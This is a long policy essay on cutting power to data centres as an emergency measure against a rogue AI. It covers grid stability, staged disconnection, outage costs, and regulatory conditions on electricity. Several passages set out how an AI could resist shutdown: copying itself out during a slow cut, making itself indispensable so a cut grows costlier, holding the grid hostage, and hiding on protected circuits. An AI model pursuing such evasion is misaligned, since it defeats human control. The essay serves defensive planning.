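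The data centers disconnected in two waves. The first took 2,970 MW off the grid, which raised the voltage, and the high voltage made another 1,099 MW disconnect about a minute later. If the authorities deliberately disconnected 3,000 MW of AI sites at once, untargeted data centers might disconnect in the same way, possibly including sites that run hospital records or payment systems.

Grid frequency rose by about 0.03 Hz per GW of disconnected load in both the 2024 event and the first wave of 2026, assuming it started near 60 Hz. At that ratio, disconnecting 10 GW of load from the Eastern grid would raise the frequency by about 0.3 Hz. The ratio may not hold for losses much larger than in these events, because it depends on having enough plants that can reduce their output. It also doesn't account for local voltage, which caused the second wave of disconnections.

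In all three events, the grid went through the whole disturbance while the chips probably kept computing on backup power. Stopping the chips from inside the building would disturb the grid in much the same way, because the grid would still lose their demand. If a developer used software to pause every copy of a popular model in the same second, demand would also drop at all the sites running it, though by less than in a full power cut because idle chips still draw some power. Only sites with no grid connection can stop without affecting anyone else's supply.

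### What NERC recommends

Much of NERC's advice on accidental losses of demand would also help with a deliberate one. After the 2024 event, NERC recommended that transmission operators study how much demand a fault could remove, watch for sudden losses, and write into their agreements how fast large customers may connect and reconnect. Demand that returns too quickly is also a problem, because generators have to increase their output to match it.

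In May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand* reports that the utilities and grid operators NERC had surveyed lacked adequate procedures for managing risks from computing sites. Their modeling tools could not predict how 77 percent of operating data center capacity (25,504 of 33,282 MW) would behave in a disturbance. Anyone planning a large deliberate cut would have the same difficulty, because the effect depends partly on how the remaining data centers respond.

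NERC has also published a voluntary guideline on large customers, which covers load shedding and restoring the system after an outage, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order issued six days before the July disturbance, gave NERC until December 31 to file its first binding standards for computing sites. *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (Patel, 2026) reported in October that the standards were going to NERC's board, and *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported that NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November.

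The first standards cover connection requirements and the data that planners need for their models. They leave out ride-through, a site's ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance, which NERC expects to address in 2027. ERCOT's ride-through rule took effect on August 1, 2026, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), but it exempts most existing sites. PJM has proposed a ride-through rule that would start on January 16, 2027, and give existing sites a year to comply, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). PJM is still working on rules for how fast sites may change their demand.

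Ride-through, the ability to stay connected when the voltage changes, would make a deliberate cut safer. A utility could still open a site's breaker, but neighboring sites should stay connected. In Kang's simulations (*Status Update*, 2025), every large computing site that met ERCOT's proposed ride-through requirement stayed on the grid through more than 30 severe faults. Real equipment may do worse than in simulations, and until existing sites comply, a cut could still cause other sites to disconnect.

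### Cutting in sequence

The grid can easily handle a selective cut. A 100 MW site is about 3% of the Texas limit, so disconnecting it would be routine. Even losing Colossus 2, which has 1,250 MW of computing, would disturb the Eastern grid about as much as the 2024 event did, or less if the site's own turbines supplied part of its power.

PJM serves around 10 GW of large computing sites, more than two and a half times the load that left the grid in July 2026. Nobody can say with confidence that the Eastern grid would survive losing all of them in the same second. In Texas, losing 10 GW would be three times the limit. Authorities who cut off a whole region's data centers at once to stop an AI system from causing a blackout could cause one themselves.

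Spreading the cut over minutes removes most of this danger, because generators can follow a gradual change, as they do with the large swings in demand every morning and evening. Before a planned cut, the operator would tell power plants to reduce their output and would prepare to switch off capacitor banks. It would then disconnect the sites in blocks, preferably far apart, and let voltage and frequency settle after each one. Disconnecting a 500 MW block in Texas would initially raise the frequency by less than 0.1 Hz per second, even with fewer generators running.

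If a site's owner cooperates, its software can reduce its power first, as in the London trial, so that the grid loses less demand when the breaker opens. But the authorities would mainly need the breaker for sites whose owners refuse or have lost control of their software, and those sites would go from full demand to zero in one step.

How much time a gradual disconnection adds depends on how much load is being disconnected. In July 2026, PJM dealt with an unplanned imbalance of about 3,900 MW in nine minutes, or roughly 430 MW a minute. At that pace, disconnecting 10 GW would take about 23 minutes. A more cautious schedule of 500 MW every two minutes would take 40 minutes. Both figures are rough because PJM had help from neighboring grids in July and a planned cut would give its power plants more warning. Either time is short compared with the week OpenAI took to recognize its own agents,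 or the day or more a court order takes.

Forty minutes could still be too long if the system is about to copy itself. In that time it could send more than half of a 525 GB model over a one-gigabit connection, and it might take the first shutdowns as a warning. The authorities should therefore disconnect the site running the dangerous system first and the others later, but they can do that only if they know where it is. If they don't, cutting off the whole region at once becomes more tempting, and they would have to choose between giving the system more time and risking a blackout.

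Operators could do some of the preparation before an emergency by working out which sites to disconnect together, how long to wait between groups, and which power plants to turn down. They would have to revise the plan as new sites opened and keep it off any network that an AI system might reach.

Reconnecting also takes planning. In July 2026, the data centers' owners reconnected about 3,800 MW of demand within half an hour, with no reported trouble. After a deliberate cut, the utility could keep the breakers locked and reconnect the sites one at a time, once power plants were ready to supply them.

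## What people lose when the power or the computing stops

The argument's fifth premise is that people can tolerate the harm from cutting the power. That harm includes the disturbance to the grid and everything people can't do while the power is off, and it depends mostly on how much the authorities disconnect. Disconnecting one training site hurts its owner and few others. Disconnecting every AI site in a region could also stop banks, shops and courts that use the same data centers, and if the grid itself goes down, people die.

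### One building

Hardly anyone outside the company depends on a site that only trains models. The developer loses any training done since it last saved a copy of the model. It also loses about $5.8 million a day for every 100,000 idle chips, at the rental price that Newkirk and colleagues use.

Many finished models run in buildings that also house other companies' services, and a recent accident suggests what shutting one down would do. Shortly after 7 a.m. on October 20, 2026, a "power event" disabled one of the three zones in Google's London cloud region. The outage lasted about eight hours, according to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*. For several hours, customers of the online bank Revolut couldn't pay by card, withdraw cash or transfer money. The video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales also failed. Cybernews' *Google Cloud outage LIVE* (2026) reported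 shoppers stranded at supermarkets and petrol stations, and CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) counted 38 affected Google services.

Many customers were still waiting for their services to return after Google had fixed the power problem. A mistaken cut could therefore disrupt services for hours even if the authorities reversed it within minutes. A cut at the substation alone would probably not affect the banks at first, because the generators that keep the AI running also power the banks' computers. The wider losses begin when the authorities stop the generators too.

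Customers can protect themselves by keeping a second copy of their service elsewhere, but they may not know where their suppliers' computers are. Scott Dawson, head of the payments company DECTA UK, asked in ITPro how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one.

### Every AI site in a region

A company with copies in two London zones could have kept working on October 20, but it would have stopped if the authorities had cut off all three zones. Cloud companies sell zones as protection against one building failing, and they don't help when a whole region is shut down.

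No government has shut down a whole region's AI sites, so it is hard to estimate what people would lose. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) cites an estimate that 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through the data centers of Loudoun County, Virginia. Even if the true share was much lower, cutting power there would affect people far from Virginia who have never used an AI model. The authorities would want to spare ordinary data centers, but a list of large electricity customers like PJM's doesn't show which ones run AI.

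Microsoft's outage of November 12 and 13, 2026, gives some sense of what a wider failure does, although software and capacity problems caused it, not a power cut. It lasted about a day and affected users in 74 countries and territories, according to CityNews. Canadian hospitals, transit agencies and governments lost their email. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that British police forces couldn't receive online crime reports, that pharmacists warned of late prescriptions, and that the credit-rating firm Morningstar DBRS put insured losses alone at $300 million to $500 million.

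A high-impact outage costs a business about $1.85 million an hour on average, according to survey figures in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). At that rate, a day's outage costs about $44 million. The average probably reflects large companies more than small ones, and many customers of a failed cloud region would lose much less.

Officials handling an AI emergency would need email and video calls. If those services ran in the region the officials had disconnected, the shutdown would also disrupt the emergency response.

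### When the grid goes down

The authorities could accidentally black out a region by disconnecting too many data centers at once. They could also do it deliberately if they couldn't find the AI system and decided to cut power to everything around it.

The Texas grid came close to a complete collapse in the freeze of February 2021, and ERCOT told utilities to disconnect up to 20,000 MW of customers to save the rest of it. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the cuts lasted about 70 hours. Utilities had meant to rotate the cuts so that no district went without power for long. But they had to disconnect so much, while keeping so many lines on for hospitals and other critical customers, that some homes stayed dark for days. The state's health department counted 246 deaths, most of them from the cold. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the cost at $80 billion to $130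 billion.

The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025, was larger but shorter. It cut off all grid demand in Spain (25,638 MW) and Portugal (5,900 MW), according to Digital Substation. A grid that has lost all power needs a black start, in which a few power plants that can start without outside electricity each supply a small area, and engineers then join the areas together. Power Peak Digest reports that eight of these areas were running in Spain by 3:30 p.m., after some attempts had failed. Portugal's transmission system was fully back at 12:22 a.m. the next day and Spain's at 4:00 a.m.

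News reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal to the blackout, from causes such as generator fumes and candle fires. Spain's main employers' federation put the country's loss at about €1.6 billion. The official investigators called it Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026).

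| | London cloud zone, 2026 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Texas, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | One of three Google zones | The whole grid, about 31,500 MW | Up to 20,000 MW |
| How long | About 8 hours | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain | About 70 hours |
| Deaths | None known | At least 8 | 246 in the state's count |
| Estimated cost | No total published | €1.6 billion for Spain | $80–130 billion |

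Texas lost less power than Spain and Portugal, but far more people died there. Its cuts lasted at least four times as long and came in freezing weather, while the Iberian blackout came on a spring day. The harm from a deliberate blackout would depend on the season and on how fast engineers could restore the supply. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, blames the Iberian collapse on many interacting factors, and officials planning a deliberate cut could easily overlook a factor of this kind.

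### What a lost megawatt-hour costs

Economists estimate the cost of outages with the value of lost load, the amount customers lose for each megawatt-hour they wanted and didn't get. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) surveyed Texan households and businesses about several hypothetical outages. It asked businesses what each outage would cost them and households what they would pay to avoid it. The state's regulator adopted the result for a one-hour outage, $35,685 per megawatt-hour, in August 2024, according to Utility Dive.

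Suppose that 1 GW of ordinary customers lose power for a day. At about $35,000 per megawatt-hour, the loss is

1,000 MW × 24 hours × $35,000 = $840 million.

That is probably too high, because an outage does much of its damage in the first hour and each later hour adds less. In the survey, the average cost fell to $10,435 per megawatt-hour for an eight-hour outage and was $13,581 for a sixteen-hour outage, the longest Brattle studied. At the sixteen-hour rate, losing 1 GW for a day would cost about $326 million.

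An AI site's owner loses much less. By Thomas's estimate of AI revenue, a 1 GW site brings in about $30 million a day, less than a tenth of the $326 million. Its customers' losses depend on whether they can switch to another provider.

The survey method undercounts the worst harms. Households valued a sixteen-hour outage at only $1,091 per megawatt-hour, so if the whole gigawatt served homes, a day without it would cost $26 million, slightly less than the AI site's revenue. That figure averages what people say they would pay, and it barely reflects the harm to someone whose breathing machine stops or whose house freezes. If the Texas power cuts of 2021 averaged 14,000 MW over 70 hours, the sixteen-hour rate would put their cost at about $13 billion, between a sixth and a tenth of the Dallas estimate. The survey didn't cover damage such as pipes bursting after three days of frost.

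### How much danger justifies which cut

Gruetzemacher divides responses to a loss of control of AI into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 covers monitoring and isolating particular systems, up to shutting down a single data center. Class 1 includes shutting down cloud regions, cutting networks and disabling robots. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of power and production, which could harm billions of people by cutting off medicine, food and water. He reserves it for cases where people are about to lose control of their future.

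Under his rule, officials should move up a class when the incident's harm roughly equals the harm the next class of response would cause. He expects a large gap between Class 0 and Class 1, because an incident too big for one data center probably involves copies in many places, not two or three. He also wants very high confidence before anyone orders a Class 2 shutdown, though he admits officials probably couldn't get it quickly.

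Uncertainty raises the threshold. Let *C* be the cost of the cut, *H* the harm that the AI system would otherwise do, *p* the chance that the alarm is real and *q* the chance that the cut stops the harm. If officials want to keep the expected loss as low as possible, they should cut when

*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*.

If there is a 10 percent chance that the alarm is real and a 50 percent chance that the cut works, the cut is justified only if the harm it could prevent is at least 20 times the losses it causes.

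| Cut | Cost | Harm that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW AI site for a day, owner's revenue only | $30 million | $600 million |
| 1 GW of ordinary customers for a day | $326 million | $6.5 billion |
| Blackout like Texas in 2021 | $80–130 billion | $1.6–2.6 trillion |

The 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments across the United States, cost its parent company about $3 billion. If a rogue agent threatened a similar attack, even weak evidence would justify cutting power to the AI site, but not blacking out a gigawatt of homes and shops. If investigators became sure that the alarm was real, the blackout would be justified too, because the harm needed to justify it would fall from $6.5 billion to about $650 million.

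### Options with global reach

Cutting power to a few sites wouldn't be enough to stop a system that has spread around the world. Vermeer looked for measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, and examined three.

The most destructive option is an electromagnetic pulse, which the military could create by exploding nuclear warheads in space. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimeter wire, which could destroy small electronics. But each explosion produces strong fields over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 of them. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and data centers are often built much like that. Power lines are more exposed, so the pulse might black out cities while many of the data centers' chips survived and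 ran on generators. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would do less damage but would be hard to complete. If all the largest network operators stopped announcing how to reach their networks, most of the internet would become unreachable, but most of those operators are probably outside the United States. American authorities have more influence over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the twelve organizations that run its central servers are American. But stored copies would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Crews could also disconnect the 10 to 20 busiest traffic exchanges and some undersea cables, but private links and satellites would still carry some traffic. Any of these measures would slow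 a rogue system without removing it, and people would have to hunt for it without the internet.

Vermeer's third option is to release AI programs against the rogue AI, either to use up the computing power it needs or to find and delete it. He considers this more promising but highly speculative. Defenders would have one advantage, because they could use whole data centers while the rogue AI scavenged for computers, but they would lose it if the authorities had already switched off the data centers.

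He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable against a system that has spread worldwide, and that preventing such a spread matters most. He left cutting power to data centers out of the study because it is a local measure, not because he thought it ineffective. He suggests that where the targets are known, authorities might cut power to a cluster or a region instead of using an electromagnetic pulse. He told USA Today that a cutoff at one building "could be trivially easy".

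### What officials asked for in an exercise

In 2025 RAND ran a two-hour exercise four times to see how American officials might respond to rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). In each run, 11 to 14 people, including current and former officials, played the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and spread worldwide.

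In all four runs, the participants wanted to shut down infected machines, but they didn't know which ones to choose or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They asked for manual backups and a list of the vulnerable infrastructure to unplug first. They also wanted estimates of the harm their own emergency measures would do (*C* in the inequality above).

Their choices depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. A Chinese attack would have called for military preparations, and a rogue AI for rapid cooperation with China. Isolating data centers that might be compromised was one of the few steps they would have taken in either case. Cutting power suits this situation, because officials could do it at a suspect site before they knew who was behind the attack.

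Many participants thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they did in the scenario. The exercise is weak evidence of what real officials would do, because the researchers chose the scenario and nobody had to live with a blackout afterwards. It is better evidence that officials would lack a list or plan to work from, because some of the players had held the jobs they were playing and still had neither.

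### Whether anyone would pull the lever

Gruetzemacher argues that being prepared for a shutdown could deter an AI system from trying to take control. If cutting the power would ruin the country, the system can expect people to hesitate, so the threat will deter it very little. Stocks of food and medicine, spare power equipment and tested plans would make the cut less harmful and the threat more believable.

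The argument assumes a system that plans ahead, knows about the preparations and has something to lose. Gruetzemacher himself notes that a system expecting its makers to replace it soon might take large risks. Deterrence also does nothing about accidental loss of control.

The owner of the data center may hesitate even when other people would lose little from a cut. Vermeer told USA Today that it wouldn't necessarily be rational for operators to use a kill switch if they aren't liable for the damage caused by not using it. Shutting down a 1 GW site for a day costs its owner about $30 million in revenue, plus claims from customers. If the owner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the alarm is real, waiting is cheaper unless ignoring a real alarm would cost it more than $300 million.

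A cut will also do more harm as more organizations depend on AI. A hospital might at first use a model to draft notes or flag urgent scans while staff still do the work themselves. If the model is reliable, the hospital hires fewer people for those tasks, the remaining staff lose practice, and the paper procedure goes unused for years. A bank that relies on a model to detect fraud would have to block payments or let fraud through when the model stopped. A grid operator might lose its demand forecasts if the software making them ran at the site it disconnected.

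Hospitals already depend on ordinary software. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, hospitals postponed operations. Gruetzemacher uses the term "slow capture" for a gradual loss of control as organizations come to depend on AI and people forget how to work without it. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries should make resilience a core part of their AI strategies as AI agents enter economic and technical systems.

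If hospitals and banks came to depend on a 1 GW AI site, and cutting its power for a day cost $300 million instead of $30 million, the harm needed to justify the cut would rise from $600 million to $6 billion. A patient rogue system would therefore have a reason to make itself useful and wait until shutting it down became more expensive.

### Holding the grid hostage

An attacker could also threaten the grid to stop the authorities from acting. Someone who controlled the power-management software at enough data centers could deliberately repeat the mass disconnection in Virginia in July 2026. In Texas, a disconnection of that size might make the grid's frequency unstable. In 2018, Princeton researchers showed in simulations that hackers could cause blackouts by switching many air conditioners and heaters on and off together. Data centers would make such an attack easier because each one draws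 as much power as thousands of homes.

The attacker could threaten to disconnect all the sites from the grid at once if anyone touches its machines. Its computers would keep running on the sites' batteries and generators. Grid operators could weaken the threat by keeping extra power plants ready to reduce their output, and by limiting how much demand any one company's software can switch at a time.

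An attacker who couldn't black out a city's data centers might also raise a false alarm, forging evidence of a rogue AI so that the authorities cut the power. Officials who prepare to cut power quickly therefore need a quick way to check the evidence, and a cut small enough that a mistake would be tolerable.

### Separating, hardening and rehearsing

The usual reply to these worries is that preparation can reduce the harm from a cut. Hospitals, payment systems and emergency services could keep their computers out of buildings with large AI clusters, or at least on separate circuits. In the 500 MW design by Challa and colleagues, separate feeders supply the power pods, so a crew with an accurate map could disconnect the AI pods and leave the others running. In Texas, utilities had too few lines they could safely switch off because they lacked such separation.

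A rogue system would have a strong reason to move onto the protected circuits, so those circuits should carry few AI chips and have their own meters. A new rack of chips would then stand out. This arrangement gets harder to maintain as hospitals and banks start to need AI chips.

Hardening means keeping essential services running when a cut goes wrong or lasts longer than planned. Hospitals need fuel for their generators, and banks need a second provider in another region that doesn't share their main provider's buildings. On a national scale, Gruetzemacher would start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. He says no government has acted on their findings. He also lists supplies of medicine and energy, and says cold countries could be especially vulnerable to losing natural gas in winter.

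Rehearsals show whether backup arrangements work. A hospital can run a ward for an afternoon with its AI tools switched off, and a cloud company can shut down a zone at an announced time to see which customers' services fail. Shutting down a 1 GW AI site for an hour would cost about $1.3 million in revenue. After the London outage, Britain's financial regulators asked Google for more information. They could learn more by testing which banks still work with that zone deliberately shut down, and then repeating the test with two zones off.

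## Setting conditions on electricity before a crisis

Separate circuits, working shutoffs and rehearsals all cost money, and the companies that would pay for them gain little in return. Authorities have the most influence over a company while its site is still waiting for power. At that stage they can decide whether to connect the site, how much power to allow and what the company must do to stay connected.

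An AI system cannot resist a decision about a data center that has not been built. Officials have months to review an application, with no forged logs and no risk that the system will copy itself while they decide. But slow decisions are exposed to lobbying, elections and lawsuits. At $2.40 per chip-hour, each week cut from a review is worth about $40 million to a company with 100,000 chips. People whom the rule may have saved from an accident will never know that, so they have less reason to defend the rule.

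Authorities could set conditions at six stages in a site's life, each with a rough precedent in a rule written for another purpose.

| Stage | What an AI rule might require | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Say who owns the site, who will use it and whether it will train or run leading models | Texas's audit of data center projects |
| Verification | Let outside inspectors check the answers and test the shutoff | Electrical inspection before a building gets power |
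| Conditional access | Pass the checks before receiving power | Connection rules in Ireland and Singapore |
| Continuing duties | Report major changes in use | Québec's draft regulation on large customers |
| Emergency interruption | Accept a tested right to cut the supply | Hydro-Québec's tariff for cryptocurrency miners |
| Limits on private generation | Meet the same conditions when using on-site power | Texas's halt on environmental permits |

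### A pause in Texas

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center project seeking a connection to the main Texas grid. Requests for new power had reached 474 GW, about 90 percent of it for data centers, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). No project could advance until ERCOT finished the audit, and ERCOT stopped its first joint study of requests of 75 MW or more.

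Developers had to disclose who controlled the project, what public money it received, how much electricity and water it would use, and whether it would generate its own power. They also had to explain how they would limit noise, light and traffic. Projects that did not comply would not be connected. The audit covered up to 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*). By November 5, 93 percent of the companies had answered (Fox 7 Austin, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

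Companies evidently answer questions when they could lose electricity by not answering. But none of the listed questions covered what the computers would do or for whom. Developers guard that information more closely than their water use, so they might have resisted or answered vaguely.

The August order may not have applied to sites that run entirely on their own power plants, or to about 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until the audit was finished. The halt had no fixed end date (National Law Review, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*, 2026). It probably covered much of what the August order may have missed, because on-site generators also need air permits.

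Abbott aimed to protect the grid, household bills and water. According to BIC Magazine's *Texas Governor Abbott directs TCEQ to halt data center permits* (2026), he wanted data centers to pay for all their electrical infrastructure and residential bills to fall.

The environmental agency announced on November 17 that ERCOT had completed the audit and that normal permit reviews had resumed. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) also reported the restart. The permit halt had lasted 57 days, and 106 days had passed since the first order. The agency's statement covered its own permits, not ERCOT's grid connections.

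Fox 7 Austin reports that SpaceX has already received an air permit for a $24 billion data center, and that ERCOT has not published its findings. Abbott has lost the governorship to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January and has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules. A developer that applied in July could therefore face a pause, a restart and a second pause within seven months.

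The episode is good evidence that a governor can quickly delay hundreds of planned sites, even in a state that had welcomed the industry. It is weaker evidence that such a pause can last long enough to write good rules. Data centers that were already running kept their power throughout.

### Québec's rules for one kind of computing

Hydro-Québec, the province's public utility, faced a similar rush from cryptocurrency miners. They had requested more than 18,000 MW, and the utility could not serve them in order of arrival without endangering the grid, according to Mondaq's *Hydro-Québec's New Framework for Digital Currency Miners*. In April 2019 the energy regulator created a separate customer class for blockchain computing, the calculations that maintain a cryptocurrency's records. It set aside 300 MW for new projects, less than 2 percent of what miners had requested. In late 2022 Hydro-Québec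 asked to suspend allocation of the remaining power, and the regulator ruled on a provisional suspension in January 2023, according to Hydro-Québec's *Québec's blockchain industry*.

Miners in this class accept that the utility may interrupt their power. The terms appear in Hydro-Québec's *Modifications proposées au tarif pour usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2026), a filing that proposes new prices. With two hours' notice, the utility may require a customer to cut its demand to 5 percent of its highest level in the past 12 months, so a mine that peaked at 20 MW would have to drop to 1 MW. It may do this for up to 300 hours (twelve and a half days) a year.

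Hydro-Québec's Rate CB is the closest existing model for an emergency clause in an AI site's contract, but it enforces the cut by charging for power used above a limit. A customer that ignores the notice pays one Canadian dollar for each kilowatt-hour above the limit, up from 58 cents in the 2024 rates listed in *Structure of medium-power Rate CB*. One dollar is several times what a miner usually earns from a kilowatt-hour, so miners have a strong financial reason to stop.

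AI chips earn much more for each kilowatt-hour they use. An H100 chip that brings in 2.40 US dollars an hour earns about 1.80 dollars per kilowatt-hour, including cooling, so an AI company could pay the penalty and keep computing at a profit. An AI contract would have to let the utility open the breaker if the customer did not comply, and cover the customer's generators too. It would also have to allow cuts longer than 300 hours, since an investigation might take a month.

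Québec's thresholds would also suit an AI rule. According to Hydro-Québec, cryptocurrency mining projects of 50 kilowatts or more need government authorization, and the utility charges more for unauthorized mining. A single modern AI rack draws more than 50 kilowatts. The threshold for other uses is 5 megawatts, enough for about 25 AI racks including overhead.

A draft regulation would add continuing duties. It went out for a 45-day consultation in December 2025 and drew comments from eleven companies and organizations, according to a Gouvernement du Québec (2026) memo. A distributor would need the minister's authorization before supplying a customer that switches from mining to data processing, or any customer of 5 MW or more that moves to a different industry, according to RRI Canada's *Tightening Oversight of Power Distribution*.

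The draft also makes it harder to split a project into pieces that each fall below the threshold. It adds up a customer's requests for the same site and use over four years, counts neighboring installations as one site, and combines the requests of companies under common control. Scher and Thiergart's hypothetical secret training sites, at about 14 MW each, would be large enough to need authorization.

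However, the regulation sorts customers by broad industry codes, and one code covers both web hosting and AI training. A data center that switched from hosting websites to training a leading model would stay in the same category, so the change would not trigger a review. An AI rule would need a narrower category and someone to check which customers belong in it. Checking would be harder than it is for cryptocurrency mining, because many mining machines can do only one calculation, while AI chips can train models, run them or simulate the weather.

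### Competing for a connection in Singapore and Ireland

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with a competition for limited capacity. The first round gave about 80 MW to four applicants. A later round offers at least 200 MW, with more possible for projects that use new sources of green energy. Because applicants outnumber places, the government can ask for things the law does not otherwise require. It could award points for a shutoff that also disconnects the batteries and generators, or for keeping hospital computers on a separate circuit.

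In December 2025, Ireland's energy regulator adopted a policy that attaches conditions to capacity instead of rationing it. A new data center must provide on-site or nearby generation or storage that matches the power it requests. It must also get 80 percent of its yearly electricity from new renewable plants in Ireland. Both conditions protect other customers, but the first makes an emergency cut harder if the generation is on the data center's side of the breaker. An AI rule modeled on Ireland's would have to add a way for authorities to disconnect that generation.

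### The right to cut supply

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, proposes that American cities include a binding emergency clause when they approve data centers. To keep homes supplied, the clause would let a city reduce or temporarily stop a data center's electricity in an emergency such as a heatwave. The group acknowledges that a city may need to work with its utility or the state's utility commission to retain this right. It also recommends that states require data centers to take part in emergency cuts and penalize those that fail to respond.

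A city could extend the clause to AI by adding an emergency to the list, such as a court finding that an AI system on the site is attacking others. Developers would probably object, as technology companies did when state legislators in PJM's region proposed interruptible service for new data centers.

A regional cap on data centers' total electricity demand could keep AI sites below the amount of demand that the local grid can safely lose at once, so that authorities could disconnect them together if necessary. Maine, for example, limits data centers to 25 percent of a power provider's sales in the state, according to the AI Now Institute.

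### How much delay a rule could add

How a rule affects a site's opening date depends on what the developer is already waiting for. The estimates below are for a developer in Dallas who applies as the rule takes effect. They assume a wait of about two and a half years for a grid connection and 18 to 24 months for gas engines.

| Rule | Delay if the site needs the grid | Delay if the developer can build a gas plant |
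|---|---|---|
| Disclosure form | None | None |
| Three-month safety review during the grid study | None | None |
| 106-day pause on grid connections | Up to three and a half months | None |
| Two-year moratorium on grid connections | Two years | None, but power costs more |
| Two-year moratorium that includes private plants | Two years | Two years |

A developer that generates its own power from gas could open a site six to twelve months earlier than it would with a grid connection. A moratorium on grid connections alone might therefore speed up some sites while making them harder to switch off. If enough developers ordered gas engines at once, the wait for engines would grow, so the moratorium might still delay later sites.

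A government can require a site to prepare for an emergency without delaying its construction, because the developer has ample time while building to install a shutoff, separate the circuits and test both.

Delaying electricity requests takes years to affect AI capacity. A request that ERCOT delayed in August 2026 would have led to a Dallas site opening around early 2029, so the pause does not affect the chips companies install before then. If every country had instead stopped all new AI capacity for those 106 days, the effect would have been immediate, and at the current growth rate the world would have ended up with roughly a quarter less capacity than otherwise. Developers could still have improved their models on the chips they already had.

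### Power limits in an international agreement

Governments that agreed to halt dangerous AI work would need a way to enforce the agreement. Barnett and colleagues rely mostly on controlling chips and give electricity two small roles. Inspectors could use electricity monitoring and satellite images to confirm that a chip factory has shut down. Barnett and colleagues judge that this needs no new technology, which is plausible, since a large factory draws tens of megawatts or more around the clock. They also list shutting down parts of the grid among the last resorts against an AI system that has spread to personal computers, though they doubt that such a system could be stopped at all.

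In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above an agreed size. Their tools include chips that stop after a set number of calculations, licenses that expire, registers of chip sales and identity checks on cloud customers. They do not propose an electricity limit.

A calculation suggests what such a limit could do. One threshold they cite is 10²⁵ calculations for a training run. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ a second, and training typically achieves perhaps a third of that. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so a run that lasts a year needs

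10²⁵ ÷ (3.3 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 960 chips,

which draw about 1.3 MW with cooling. To prevent such runs, governments would have to limit every site to about 1.3 MW, and thousands of ordinary data centers need more than that. A limit of 100 MW would allow about 8 × 10²⁶ calculations a year, so it would stop only the very largest runs. It would also have to fall by almost 30 percent a year to keep up with more efficient chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise their thresholds regularly, and a power limit would need the same treatment.

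An electricity limit works on chips that companies already own. The tamper-proof modules that Al Ramiah and colleagues favor for the long term need several years of research. Transformers already exist, and one built for 20 MW cannot carry 100 MW for long, whatever software the site runs. Foreign inspectors could read the transformer's rating and look for generators or a second connection.

Governments could therefore give undeclared sites small connections and reserve large ones for declared sites that accept inspection. This would help concentrate AI chips in a small number of registered data centers, a measure Barnett and colleagues list. A cheating state could still split a run between small sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge the same loophole in limits on individual chips.

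### Moving out of reach

Developers who dislike the conditions can go elsewhere, as China's cryptocurrency miners did. When Singapore stopped approving data centers, many companies built across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, which had only a few megawatts of data centers in 2021 and several hundred by 2025. A company can also stay in the country and use power from outside the grid.

How many companies leave depends on how demanding the rule is. A company would hardly move a billion-dollar project to avoid a confidential form and a shutoff test, but it might move to avoid a two-year moratorium. Moving also takes time, and that delay partly serves a government that wants a slowdown. Countries that host most of the world's AI sites could adopt the same conditions, and regulators could attach them to air permits and gas connections as well as to grid service. Neither measure works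 against a government that wants to attract AI companies with fewer rules.

### Who would judge the AI

Energy regulators understand transformers and electricity prices, but they don't know how to judge whether an AI model might deceive its makers. If they had to make that judgment, they would either guess or approve every applicant.

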